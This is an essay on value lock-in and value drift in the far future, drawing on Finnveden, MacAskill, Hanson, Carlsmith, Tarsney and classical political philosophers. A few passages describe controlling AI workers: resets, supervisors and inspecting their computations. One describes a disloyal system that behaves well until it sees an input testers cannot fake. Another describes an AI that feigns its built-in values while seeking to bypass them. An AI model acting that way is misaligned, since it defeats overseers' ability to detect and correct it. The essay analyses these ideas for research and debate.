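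All these figures assume that errors are independent. If each period also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an error that affects every copy in the same way, then with nine copies this shared error is already about eighty times as likely as a failed repair. Adding a thousand copies would not make it less likely. Some shared errors are physical, such as a meteor hitting the building, and keeping the copies far apart protects against those. Distance doesn't protect against a shared change in how the copies interpret what they store. For example, nine identical guardians of the rule "relieve suffering" could all learn about a new kind of mind and wrongly conclude that its distress doesn't count. Every stored bit would still be correct, and a vote among the guardians would be unanimous, so it would not reveal the mistake.

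### Asking the original

An institution's AI systems have to learn about the world to act in it, and learning may change what they want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize that error correction can't prevent this. But the stored original has learned nothing since the institution's founders saved it, so when a new or high-stakes question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

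What the fresh copy hears may sway it, so the institution starts many copies, gives them the evidence and arguments in different orders, lets them discuss the case and takes a majority vote. It can control its ordinary workers by resetting them often to a state it has already tested, having supervisors who know less about the work approve each new idea, putting the workers through simulated crises and inspecting their internal computations. A disloyal system might behave well until it sees something that testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Supervisors would have to watch a system closely whenever it received such an input.

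The hardest part is telling drift from learning. In their full argument for Forethought, the three suggest some signs of drift. The later version of the mind may want something that plainly contradicts what the original said. The original may hear a fair summary of the later version's reasoning and be sure that the later version has broken a rule. Or the later version's verdict may depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as which argument it heard first. They admit that the original's reaction is an awkward test, because leaving out a crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible. Someone who hears that a surgeon cut off a child's leg, but not that the operation saved the child's life, may think the surgeon has lost all sympathy.

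Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that any of this would catch a flaw common to all the copies. He imagined a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every mind there shares the weakness in reasoning that makes it convincing, so the civilisation adopts the design and ends up producing something other than pleasure. Finnveden and colleagues had suggested that a very cautious institution could halt progress in philosophy. Wei Dai didn't see how anyone could build a filter for bad philosophical arguments without already knowing how to recognise them. He also thought that new technologies often raise philosophical questions, so an institution could hardly stop philosophy and continue with engineering.

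Finnveden largely agreed. He said an institution could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on technology and allow none to do anything resembling ethics, but he thought this seemed a bad idea. For civilisations that want to keep thinking about ethics, he guessed that plenty of time, many reviewers and an open mind would usually lead to the right answer where there is one. That is a hope about reasoning in general, and the copying and voting contribute little to it. The scheme is therefore most secure for institutions that stop thinking about ethics, and sympathy is a poor value to fix this way because the beings who might need it will keep changing.

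### Keeping rivals out

Preserving a value perfectly does not help the founders if someone else conquers them, so the three assume a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, at least for a while. They think it might arise if most of the world's great powers agreed to set it up. It could then manufacture far more loyal AI systems than any opposition could, and would not need human soldiers who might change sides. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argue that permanent loyalty is much easier to get from AI supporters than from human ones.

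The dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space on their own, so it wouldn't necessarily have to control everyday life. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it, since it could keep copies of everything across the Earth and use energy sources that keep working when dust blocks out the sun. Alien civilisations are the main outside threat, because they might be stronger than the institution, but the three expect first contact to be billions of years away.

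The founders also wouldn't need all of this on the first day. They could begin with enough stability for a few decades and add more as they learned. People who weren't yet sure of their values could do the same, becoming less likely to change course as they grew more confident, and there might never be a particular moment when lock-in happened.

### Sympathy in storage

To use the scheme to preserve what the mother felt for her son when he burned his hand, people today would first have to decide what to store. A written rule to relieve suffering would leave later readers to decide what suffering is. An emulation of the mother would keep her wince, but she cares most about her own son. Every copy of her would ask about the same boy, long after his death, and might care much less about anyone else's child.

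The founders would probably do better with an AI that had studied how she and many other people respond to thousands of cases. It would notice that human sympathy weakens with distance and often fails towards enemies. Someone would have to tell it whether these limits are part of the value of sympathy or failures to live up to it. Error correction would then preserve that answer, whether or not it was good.

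Suppose a later society contains artificial minds that nobody foresaw. When one of their parts fails, they enter a state that they try to get out of. But they never complain about it, and they decline offers to remove the capacity for it because it warns them of faults. The institution asks its stored judge whether these minds are suffering and whether anybody should intervene. The judge has never heard of such minds, so somebody has to describe them. It may order relief if it is told that they struggle to escape a condition they can't switch off, but it may not if it is told that the state is a fault warning. Copies of the judge that receive different descriptions will probably disagree.

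That disagreement is a sign of drift by the scheme's own test, but it might only show that the original value never settled the question. The institution can still have a central interpreter choose one answer and make everyone follow it. That answer could then stand for a million years, even though the opposite answer would have fit what the mother valued about as well.

It also matters who is supposed to have the sympathy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect an institution with complicated goals to put most of its effort into a central interpreter and have its other AI systems do what the interpreter wants. Obedience is easier to check than agreement with complicated values, and if each system had its own version of the values, the versions might slowly diverge and conflict. But in a society built like this, only the interpreter would need to care about suffering, since everyone else could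 relieve it out of obedience.

The judge might even object to its own treatment. The same Forethought document acknowledges that constantly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that resetting artificial ones perhaps would too, though it suggests some artificial minds might be unharmed. A sympathetic judge that learned the institution had woken and erased a million copies of it might rule that the practice should stop.

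### Other routes to permanence

In his 2025 Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adopts this argument and adds other mechanisms, several of which don't need a stored judge. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

People who preferred to die could design their heirs. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to do the same for biological children. A dictator would then not need to spy on citizens, because they would sincerely approve of the regime. The same power could entrench a free society's mistakes. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works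 similarly, it could end when each generation designs the next to agree with it.

People might also rewrite themselves. A zealot could choose to make their religious certainty immune to evidence, and social pressure might lead much more moderate people to make some of their opinions permanent. The same ability could help preserve sympathy, because a person who feared becoming callous with age or power could choose to go on caring, and to go on wanting to care.

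MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a way that control might become permanent before anyone has the technology for permanent control. A world government that can secure itself for ten years could use that time to find a way to last another twenty, then another forty. After twenty such stages, it would have lasted more than ten million years. But if each stage had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through all twenty would be only about 36 percent. The government would therefore have to make each stage more likely to succeed than the last, which MacAskill thinks advancing technology would allow. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have done something like this, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on their liberal ideas.

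MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance here measures how widely the possible long-run futures would be spread if we scored each one for how good it is. On this estimate, someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 would still face, on average, two thirds of the variance we face now, and their best forecast would have a correlation of about 0.58 with the eventual score. Much would remain open, but one century would still have an enormous influence on everything after it. The figure is MacAskill's judgement, and he doesn't derive it from a model.

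Some readers of his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…?*, thought designed beings and self-modification would have the opposite effect. They compared these changes to faster evolution, in which those who fix their values lose to those who can still change. One reader added that people crave novelty and would use such powers to explore. This objection is fair where many groups compete, but it has less force if one group controls the editing, since that group can forbid everyone else's experiments.

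### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They allow that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders couldn't later change, or that most people may come to similar values after enough thought. They are most confident about storage and defence against rivals, and less sure that AI systems could keep their goals. They think millions of years of stability on Earth is particularly achievable, because a civilisation could simply stagnate. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but when they give a number for plausibility, they say only "at least 20%". Wei Dai replied that the feasibility of lock-in matters less than how much value it would sacrifice, since the only method that works might throw away 99 percent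 of what the future could have been worth.

Above all, they assume that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which nobody had done when they wrote. They argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the solution. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could take its time because it wouldn't have to compete with anyone using less careful methods. Its AI systems' values would only need to be similar to the founders'. Approximate values are reasonable for a ban on weapons, where odd cases hardly matter as long as the institution stops the flagrant ones. They are riskier for sympathy, because if the stored judge has a slightly wrong idea of suffering, careful preservation will keep that error in place for as long as the institution lasts.

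Another commenter, Michael Plant, asked how this fitted with the view that people won't be able to align AI at all. Finnveden quoted Yudkowsky in reply, who thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably let us build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky doubts that people will work out the methods in time, while Finnveden and his co-authors ask what people could do with those methods. If alignment fails, they expect AI with unintended goals to end up in charge, rather than human society to carry on as before.

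*Against Coercion* (2026) raises the related worry that an AI which didn't share the values built into its "digital DNA" would pretend to hold them while looking for a way to delete or bypass them. It proposes building agents that can recognise for themselves why happiness or creativity matters. That might make the values more secure, but the founders would have to accept that such an agent could decide these things don't matter.

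### Doubts about permanence

Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, grants that an intelligent agent has strong reasons to protect its goals. For example, a book-lover would hate to become someone who enjoys burning books. He also thinks that goals might change for a long time and then become fixed, as a ball rolling around a golf course may eventually fall into a hole and stay there. But he leans towards thinking that goals are hard to preserve. A future AI may be more like an economy than a single agent, with no overall goal to protect. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so without vigorous efforts to prevent it, AGI might make values change faster than they ever have.

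Self-improvement makes the problem worse. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's point that an AI which can't prove its changes correct runs a separate risk with each one. If that risk were one in a billion, the AI would have a 37 percent chance of keeping its goals through a billion changes. Going back to the stored original could repair some of this damage, provided the original could still understand what its descendants were doing. Tomasik similarly doubts that keeping a human in charge would work, because voters already struggle to judge policy in their own countries, and a galaxy of fast digital minds would be far harder to follow.

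He also argues that even if the whole scheme worked, values might drift for a long time before anyone fixed them, perhaps so far that they would be almost completely alien to us. He pictures a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will keep getting longer forever. People who expect the recent growth of compassion to continue indefinitely may be making the same mistake. He thinks it would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have lived, we were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This is a good reason not to assume that lock-in will favour us, but it is a weaker reply to the claim that AGI is coming soon and will give whoever has it an opportunity that no earlier creature had.

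Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, disputes the claim that immortality would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate part that nothing else can disturb. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to giving one power permanent control is a single AI suddenly outstripping everyone else, which he has long considered unlikely. Even that power would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

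These examples are stronger evidence against immortality alone than against the full scheme, since no city can restore its founders from a backup and ask them what they meant. But a stored judge of suffering might still fail through something like software rot. An old program often stops working, although nobody has altered it, because everything around it has changed.

Holden Karnofsky had already argued in 2021, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, that lock-in was possible. He described virtual environments that would reset themselves if anything important changed, and noted that a society without lock-in has repeated chances to adopt it but may never go back once it does. He called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident. He had also relied on informal notes by Riedel, so his agreement with *AGI and Lock-in* is not independent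 support.

Karnofsky thinks technology could eliminate ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but he is much less sure about competition between societies. Competition might stop forcing change if one power got too far ahead to be challenged, if the leading powers divided up the galaxy and kept to the agreement, or if space settlements were easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happens, rivals could force even rulers with complete control at home to give up their values. The long-run result might still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings could fill most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources, whatever anyone had wanted.

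## The case that later values cannot be chosen

Robin Hanson expects values to keep changing no matter what anyone builds to prevent it. His main argument is that human culture is very plastic and will change faster as technology and the economy speed up. This argument doesn't depend on artificial minds. Even ordinary human descendants, he says, would soon be "unaligned" with us.

The forecast of faster change relies partly on how much economic growth has already sped up. Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago it took about 1,000 years to double, and 20,000 years ago it took about a quarter of a million. The fiftyfold speedup that Hanson forecasts would cut the doubling time to under four months. If values kept pace, a forty-year-old could expect to see as much cultural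 change by sixty as would now take a thousand years. Older people would then share the world with younger and more powerful people whose values they found alien. Hanson thinks the older people might retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he doesn't think even that is assured.

He attributes most past change to competition between cultures. The values of cultures that lasted, grew or attracted imitators became common, and argument played little part. On his account, farming made people more obedient and hierarchical, and growing wealth has since let them return partway to the habits of foragers. They now behave like farmers at work and like foragers at home, favouring democracy, travel and art.

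In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace suggested to Hanson that only instrumental values change much, and that a core of values, such as experiencing happiness, stays the same. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us. He also doubted that people know which of their values are the core ones. Someone who wants both profits and popularity may not know which they want for the sake of the other. Mowshowitz objected that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and come to approve of much of it, including the end of slavery. Hanson answered by listing changes the Greek would mind, such as our neglect of the old gods, family lineages and elders.

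Both men are guessing how dead people would react. But Hanson's list is mostly about whom people worship, obey and marry. It includes no society that stopped minding when its own children were hurt, and human values could change easily in some ways and much less easily in others. Grace herself has pointed out why any such limits may not last. Until now, each generation has been genetically almost the same as the one before, which protected whatever is most basic in human nature. Genetic engineering, drugs and the editing of emulated minds could remove that protection.

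If Hanson is right, nobody will determine later values by ordinary means, but we will still influence them. He expects artificial minds to inherit many of our values and disagreements, including the one between Plato and Aristotle, because people will train them on human culture and buy the ones that behave as we do.

### A one percent leak

A value can become rare because people fail to pass it on, or because the people who hold it leave fewer successors. A defence against one may do nothing about the other.

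Even a small chance of failing to pass on a value in each generation makes the value unlikely to survive over a long enough period. If a society keeps sympathy from one 25-year generation to the next with probability 0.99, and never regains it once lost, the chance that it still has sympathy after n generations is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 0.67 after a thousand years (40 generations) and about 0.02 after ten thousand years (400 generations).

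The result depends heavily on the failure rate. If it were one in a thousand per generation, the chance after 10,000 years would be back at 0.67, which is why the designers of permanent institutions put so much effort into error correction. Faster change would lower the chance over any given period. If Hanson's fiftyfold increase applied to this example, 400 generations of drift would take only two centuries.

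It also matters whether a lost value can come back. Suppose a society without sympathy has a 0.005 chance of regaining it in each generation. After 10,000 years, a society that began with sympathy has a 33.5 percent chance of having it, and one that began without it has a 33.3 percent chance. Sympathy never disappears for good in this version, but by then the founders' wishes make almost no difference. Drift therefore defeats attempts to fix values in place even if it only destroys them. If it can also restore them, it defeats steering too, and over a long enough period it removes the founders' influence on that value.

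### Perfect copies still compete

Biologists separate transmission from selection with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let z be how much of some trait an individual has, and w its fitness, meaning the number of successors it leaves. Z and W are the averages of these across the population. Write Δz for the difference between an individual and the average of its own successors. Then the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next is

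ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

The covariance term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term measures how far successors differ from the individuals they came from, giving more weight to individuals with many successors. E stands for an average over the population.

Now let z be 1 for anyone with sympathy and 0 for anyone without it. If parents copy their values perfectly, every Δz is zero and the transmission part vanishes, but the covariance doesn't change. Grace likewise argued that even if all parents could have children with exactly their own values, some would have more children than others, and humanity's values would keep shifting. She added that parents might not want exact copies. They might choose to leave out their own weakness for fudge and add a stronger work ethic,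 and then values could change very fast.

Suppose that 99 percent of a population has sympathy, and that the sympathetic leave 1 percent fewer successors per generation than everyone else. The ratio of sympathetic to unsympathetic individuals starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 when

99 × 0.99ⁿ = 1, so n = ln 99 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 457

Hardly anyone would notice the decline at first. In the first generation, the share of the population with sympathy falls from 99 percent to 98.99 percent. When half the population has sympathy, the share is falling by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation. After another 457 generations, it is only 1 percent.

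For humans, 457 generations is about 11,400 years, roughly the time since the first farmers. Minds that copied themselves once a day would go through that many generations in fifteen months.

So faithful transmission alone can't guarantee that a value lasts in a population. Anyone who could change how many successors different minds leave could still steer the population's values, because they would be changing the covariance directly. The example also assumes a 1 percent disadvantage that stays the same as sympathy becomes rarer. If the unsympathetic did well only by exploiting the sympathetic, their advantage would shrink as victims became scarcer.

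### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways this could end. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, because it does each task better, until highly productive activity continues with nobody conscious behind it. In the other, minds remain but have given up everything that doesn't help them compete, including play, humour and love. Bostrom thought these might have evolved partly as displays that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, and that future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their quality.

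Carlsmith took up this worry in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He listed concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering among the things that fierce competition might erode. He thinks human workers will certainly lose out to machines in the long run, but that this needn't matter much for human values. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, for example, the parent supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. An artificial guard could be far better than a human one and still protect the child because the parent cares. The harder problem for Carlsmith is whether caring about the child is itself a competitive handicap, even with a perfectly obedient guard.

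A powerful reply is that an agent's values need not affect how much influence it gains. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposes an assumption for use in arguments about AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one and gain a similar amount of influence. If a paperclip maximiser would save, invest and build defences, so can a utilitarian. The two behave identically until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds. In Price's terms, everyone has the same w whatever their z, so the covariance is zero and selection stops.

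Carlsmith tests this with imaginary beings he calls locusts, a name he later regretted because it makes them sound like pests. They want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn nearly all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next. Even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do this, because it wants some of the galaxy left to make into paperclips.

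Sympathetic agents have particular trouble with strategy-stealing. If the winning strategy involves cruelty or exploitation, an agent who minds suffering can't adopt it without causing what it wants to prevent, while a paperclip maximiser can adopt it without compromising its goal. Sympathetic agents also find it harder to wait. A paperclip maximiser loses little by investing for a million years before making any paperclips, but a mother who put off helping until she had secured the galaxy would be too late to help a boy with a burnt hand. A sympathetic mind has to use some of its resources to help along the way, and competitors who don't will grow a little faster.

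Caring what one's successors value can also slow expansion. An agent that wants every copy of itself to stay sympathetic has to check the copies, and may hesitate to send them where it can't check them. Rulers have had the same reason to hesitate before founding colonies that might break away. An agent that is happy for its descendants to prosper with any values can expand without these checks.

Wei Dai objected to Christiano that people aren't ideal strategists. He argued that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the owner's goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. People may not even understand the strategies they are supposed to be stealing. Christiano shared some of this worry, particularly that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed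 a good idea at the time. He also allowed that AI systems might care more about the long term than people do, and expected this to give them a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that losing even once could mean giving up much of what the universe has to offer.

Strategy-stealing is therefore a better defence for values whose holders can wait to act on them and don't mind what they do in the meantime. It shows that selection needn't favour bad values in general, so steering later values remains possible. But it is still quite plausible that sympathy has the 1 percent disadvantage.

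### Perhaps sympathy pays

Sympathy could also be a net advantage. Suppose sympathetic minds lose 1 percent of their successors through the help they give, but gain 2 percent because others trust them and want to work with them. A sympathetic minority of 1 percent would then grow to half the population in about 460 generations. This is a weaker claim than the idea that cooperation would create sympathy in minds that never had any. It assumes that some minds are already sympathetic, and requires only that the benefits of cooperation make up for the successors they lose by helping.

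Competition also has no single winner. Carlsmith remarked that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Which values spread will depend on what else is around, and sympathetic minds might survive in an ecosystem indefinitely.

For some time, human customers will do much of the selecting. Hanson guessed that people would pay at least 5 percent more for an artificial cook or chauffeur that had real experiences, while Grace thought they might prefer one that had none. Hanson thinks the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious may be to make it conscious. The same might be true of sympathy, but customers reward the appearance of sympathy, so an imitation would sell just as well until somebody could tell the difference.

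Carlsmith finds the appeal to cooperation only slightly reassuring, because it gives nobody a reason to be nice to the weak. Selection would favour concern for partners who can return it. It might also favour concern for one's own young, as it did in mammals, but minds that copy themselves as finished adults have no young. The sympathy that survived might extend only to those worth trading with.

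If sympathy does survive because it is advantageous, present people won't have chosen it, since it would have become common anyway, just as successors who need to fly will have wings of some kind whether or not we want them to. That would be good for those who suffer in the far future, but it also means that effort spent now on preserving sympathy may change very little.

### Effects that wash out

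Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, quantifies this. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an attempt is worth a lot only if the state matters, we can make it more likely, it would last, and its absence would also have lasted. Sympathy could fail the last condition, because later generations might rediscover it within a few centuries if it were lost. Saving it now would then gain only those centuries.

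He represents all the ways an effect can vanish by events that leave the world in the same condition whatever people did earlier. A regime that stamped out sympathy everywhere would be one, and a revival that spread it everywhere would be another. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit, for a world that stays the same size, is

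p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the probability of the better state, v is how much better it is per year, and the integral covers the whole future. When the future is long, this comes to about pv/r.

Tarsney's example compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on preventing human extinction would, on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, raise the chance of survival by two in a hundred trillion. If humanity stays on Earth and lives 6 billion healthy years of life annually, that increase is worth an expected 0.00012 healthy years annually. To match the public health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average, so r would have to be below about 0.000000012.

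The prospects are much better if civilisation spreads into space, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Halving r then multiplies the benefit by about sixteen over much of the range. At a tenth of the speed of light, and with modest populations around each star, work to prevent extinction is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135, about one such event every 7,400 years.

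In the earlier example, sympathy had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every 25 years, an annual rate of about 0.0004, which is three times too high. With the rest of Tarsney's figures unchanged, an attempt to preserve sympathy would be worth about an eightieth as much as the public health programmes. The comparison is rough, since those figures describe extinction, and people may be able to affect values more cheaply. But Tarsney suspects that r is higher for social values than for extinction, because later people can more easily undo a change in values, or make the same change themselves if we fail to.

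Uncertainty about r strengthens the opposing case. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that humanity will settle space and, if it does, one in a thousand that r is as low as one in a million. Those odds alone make work to prevent extinction worth about 47 times as much as public health. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all the expected value comes from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He thinks a person might reasonably refuse to let such probabilities determine their choices.

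Tarsney also separates two complaints that people often confuse. One is that nothing we could do would make a lasting difference. The other is that some actions would, but we can't tell which. He finds the second much more plausible, because someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. If he is right, our ignorance makes it hard to steer the future deliberately, but our actions could still influence it in ways nobody intends.

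Some kinds of drift don't erase the effects of earlier changes. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values get better or worse by one step at random in each period. If someone raised the society's values by one step today, perhaps by making people slightly kinder, those values would be one step higher, on average, at every later time than they would otherwise have been. This influence would last even though the values kept changing.

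In his reply to the washing-out argument on Forethought, MacAskill argues that past upheaval is a poor guide to the future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces wildly before it settles into a slot. New inventions have often overturned the values of the societies that made them, but one day there may be nothing important left to invent. He also challenges the view that preventing extinction is the only thing anyone can do that lasts. He thinks that if humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, so extinction too would mainly affect who was here. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future already believes that some civilisations will be predictably better than others.

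This is a good answer to anyone who infers from history alone that all effects fade. But it doesn't establish when values will settle, and if they drift for thousands of years first, the people who influence the final result may be born long after us.

### Ending the competition

If selection is the problem, people could agree to stop it. Carlsmith thinks they have a fair chance of reaching such an agreement where competition leaves everyone worse off. For example, two countries in an arms race would both like smaller arsenals, and two civilisations racing to settle space would both prefer not to waste most of what they find. Better technology may make such agreements easier to verify and keep.

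They don't help against locusts, who enjoy the race. The other civilisations would have to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or keep them too weak to matter. Bostrom had similarly argued that, in some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of beings flourish could keep evolution from eliminating everything we care about.

Such a policy could be mild. In the example with the 1 percent disadvantage, a tax that reduced the number of successors of unsympathetic minds by 1 percent would stop the decline. But the authorities would have to identify which minds were sympathetic, and collect the tax everywhere for as long as the disadvantage lasted. Minds that only imitated sympathy would escape the tax and keep their advantage, so the policy might select for minds that are good at imitating sympathy.

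Even a government strong enough to suppress competition outside itself still has competition within it. Departments compete for budgets and officials for promotion, and even within one mind some habits of thought crowd out others. Carlsmith worries about a steady pull towards valuing power for its own sake, because agents who value it that way may pursue it harder than agents who want it as a means to something else. An authority set up to protect sympathy could slowly fill with people who cared mainly about preserving the institution.

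Hanson also thinks time is limited. In his conversation with Grace, he said that once colonists leave for another star, a whole civilisation can no longer discuss and control its own changes. He would still rather they went, even though he expects their descendants to be very strange. Anyone who hopes to end selection by agreement probably has to do so before the colonists leave, or send the agreement with them in minds that can't abandon it.

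If coordination works, people set the covariance, so they can again steer later values and perhaps even fix them. Hanson's case therefore relies on a political forecast as much as on anthropology. The forecast is that nobody will gain enough control over reproduction, copying and settlement to decide which values spread.

### A reason to steer harder

Hanson uses his argument to calm fears of AI. If human descendants would have drifted just as far, he sees little reason to be especially afraid of artificial ones. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, accepts the history for the sake of argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants were as alien to us as paperclip maximisers, and we would judge their world worthless even after careful thought, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over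 human values too. That control can leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, so it needn't freeze today's opinions.

Hanson often asks whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everybody is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be grateful that we hadn't interfered. He would ask whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. Perhaps they would, since if we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might agree that preventing its abolition would have been a mistake.

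But Hanson can't easily give that answer, since he denies that reasoning did much to change values. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, that they should still have been relaxed about their descendants, and that we should be just as relaxed about ours. Carlsmith asks why we should welcome a future that would horrify us in the same way.

Carlsmith's reply is about what people have reason to want. Hanson could accept all of it and still think that people can't steer how values change. He told Grace that delaying change to gain more control would probably make no difference in the long run. But the two claims affect each other, because the worse the drift looks, the harder people will try to stop it, and the less safe it is to predict that nobody will succeed.

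Carlsmith doesn't find that prospect comforting. In his 2025 talk, he compared suppressing rival values to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He still thought the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition.

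## The case that choosing for successors is presumptuous

Someone with enough control over copying and settlement to decide which values spread would still need a right to use that control. Critics deny that anyone has such a right, but for different reasons, and a good answer to one critic often doesn't answer the others.

### No generation may bind the next

Immanuel Kant, in *An Answer to the Question* (1784), asked whether a synod of clergymen could swear to an unalterable creed and so bind the people to it for ever. He thought such a contract would be void, even if the highest power in the state ratified it, because one age has no right to stop the next from adding to its knowledge and correcting its errors. Kant's test for any law is whether a people could impose it on itself. A people might accept a fixed creed for a short, definite time while it waited for something better, as long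 as scholars could publish their criticisms, but it could not accept a creed that nobody may publicly doubt, even for one lifetime.

Thomas Paine argued in *The Rights of Man* that no generation owns the generations after it, any more than one man owns another. He was answering Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution. Burke had relied on the English Parliament of 1688, which submitted itself, its heirs and their posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine noted that English law didn't even let a parent control a child past the age of twenty-one. He thought old laws stay in force only because living people could repeal them and don't, which he counted as consent. People can't give that kind of consent to a law they are forbidden ever to repeal.

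In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson tried to calculate how long a generation's authority lasts. He held that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but may not use it up or load it with debts for their successors. From a French table of deaths, he calculated that a stable society with 23,994 births a year would contain 348,417 people over twenty-one, half of whom would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that the majority that made a law no longer exists, so he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt expires after 19 years. He didn't think the power of repeal was a good enough substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, bribery and unfair representation often stop a majority from repealing what it dislikes.

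In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison was sceptical of Jefferson's principle, though he liked it as a curb on unjust burdens. He argued that the living inherit the improvements that the dead made to the earth, and owe something in return. Borrowing to repel an invasion, for example, also benefits people not yet born. Laws that kept expiring would unsettle property and might leave a country without a government. Madison preferred to presume that people assent to old laws unless they object.

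Madison's argument gives some support to passing on sympathy, because a society whose members care about one another is more like an improvement than a debt. But Paine, Jefferson and Madison all assume that successors form their own values. People who dislike a law can repeal it. If their makers designed them to like it, they will never want to, and their failure to repeal it is no evidence of consent. Another problem is that Jefferson's limit depends on death. If minds never died, the majority that made a law would still be there a million years later, and by his reasoning the law would still be valid.

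Kant's test works better for designed minds, because it depends on whether successors can discover and correct mistakes. Successors who began with sympathy would pass if they could reconsider it, but not if they were unable to doubt it, however good a value sympathy is.

### Old birds and poultry-keepers

C. S. Lewis raised a deeper objection in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed that cultures everywhere had recognised one objective moral law, which he called the Tao. A teacher who accepts the Tao passes on something that binds teacher and pupil alike, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. Lewis contrasted this with a poultry-keeper, who shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about. His example was a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. A father who believes this is sharing what he takes to be a truth, but one who only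 finds it useful for sons to believe it is treating his son as the poultry-keeper treats the birds.

Lewis thought science might eventually let one generation decide what all later people would value. A few hundred "conditioners" would then rule billions of people, and the last humans would have the least power. His objection was that the conditioners, even if they weren't wicked, would have no basis for choosing. If they are deciding whether later people should feel sympathy, they can't rely on their own sympathy, because it is one of the things under review. They can't appeal to a duty to posterity either, since they are also deciding whether anybody will go on feeling that duty. They can only follow their strongest impulses. Some of their impulses may be kind, but it would be luck if those were the strongest.

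Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, calls Lewis's book sloppy in places but thinks its worry applies to people now working on AI, who intend to produce values in other minds and many of whom are anti-realists. He points out that Lewis gives these people no advice. If there is no Tao, believing in one won't free anybody from tyranny, and may make the tyranny harder to notice.

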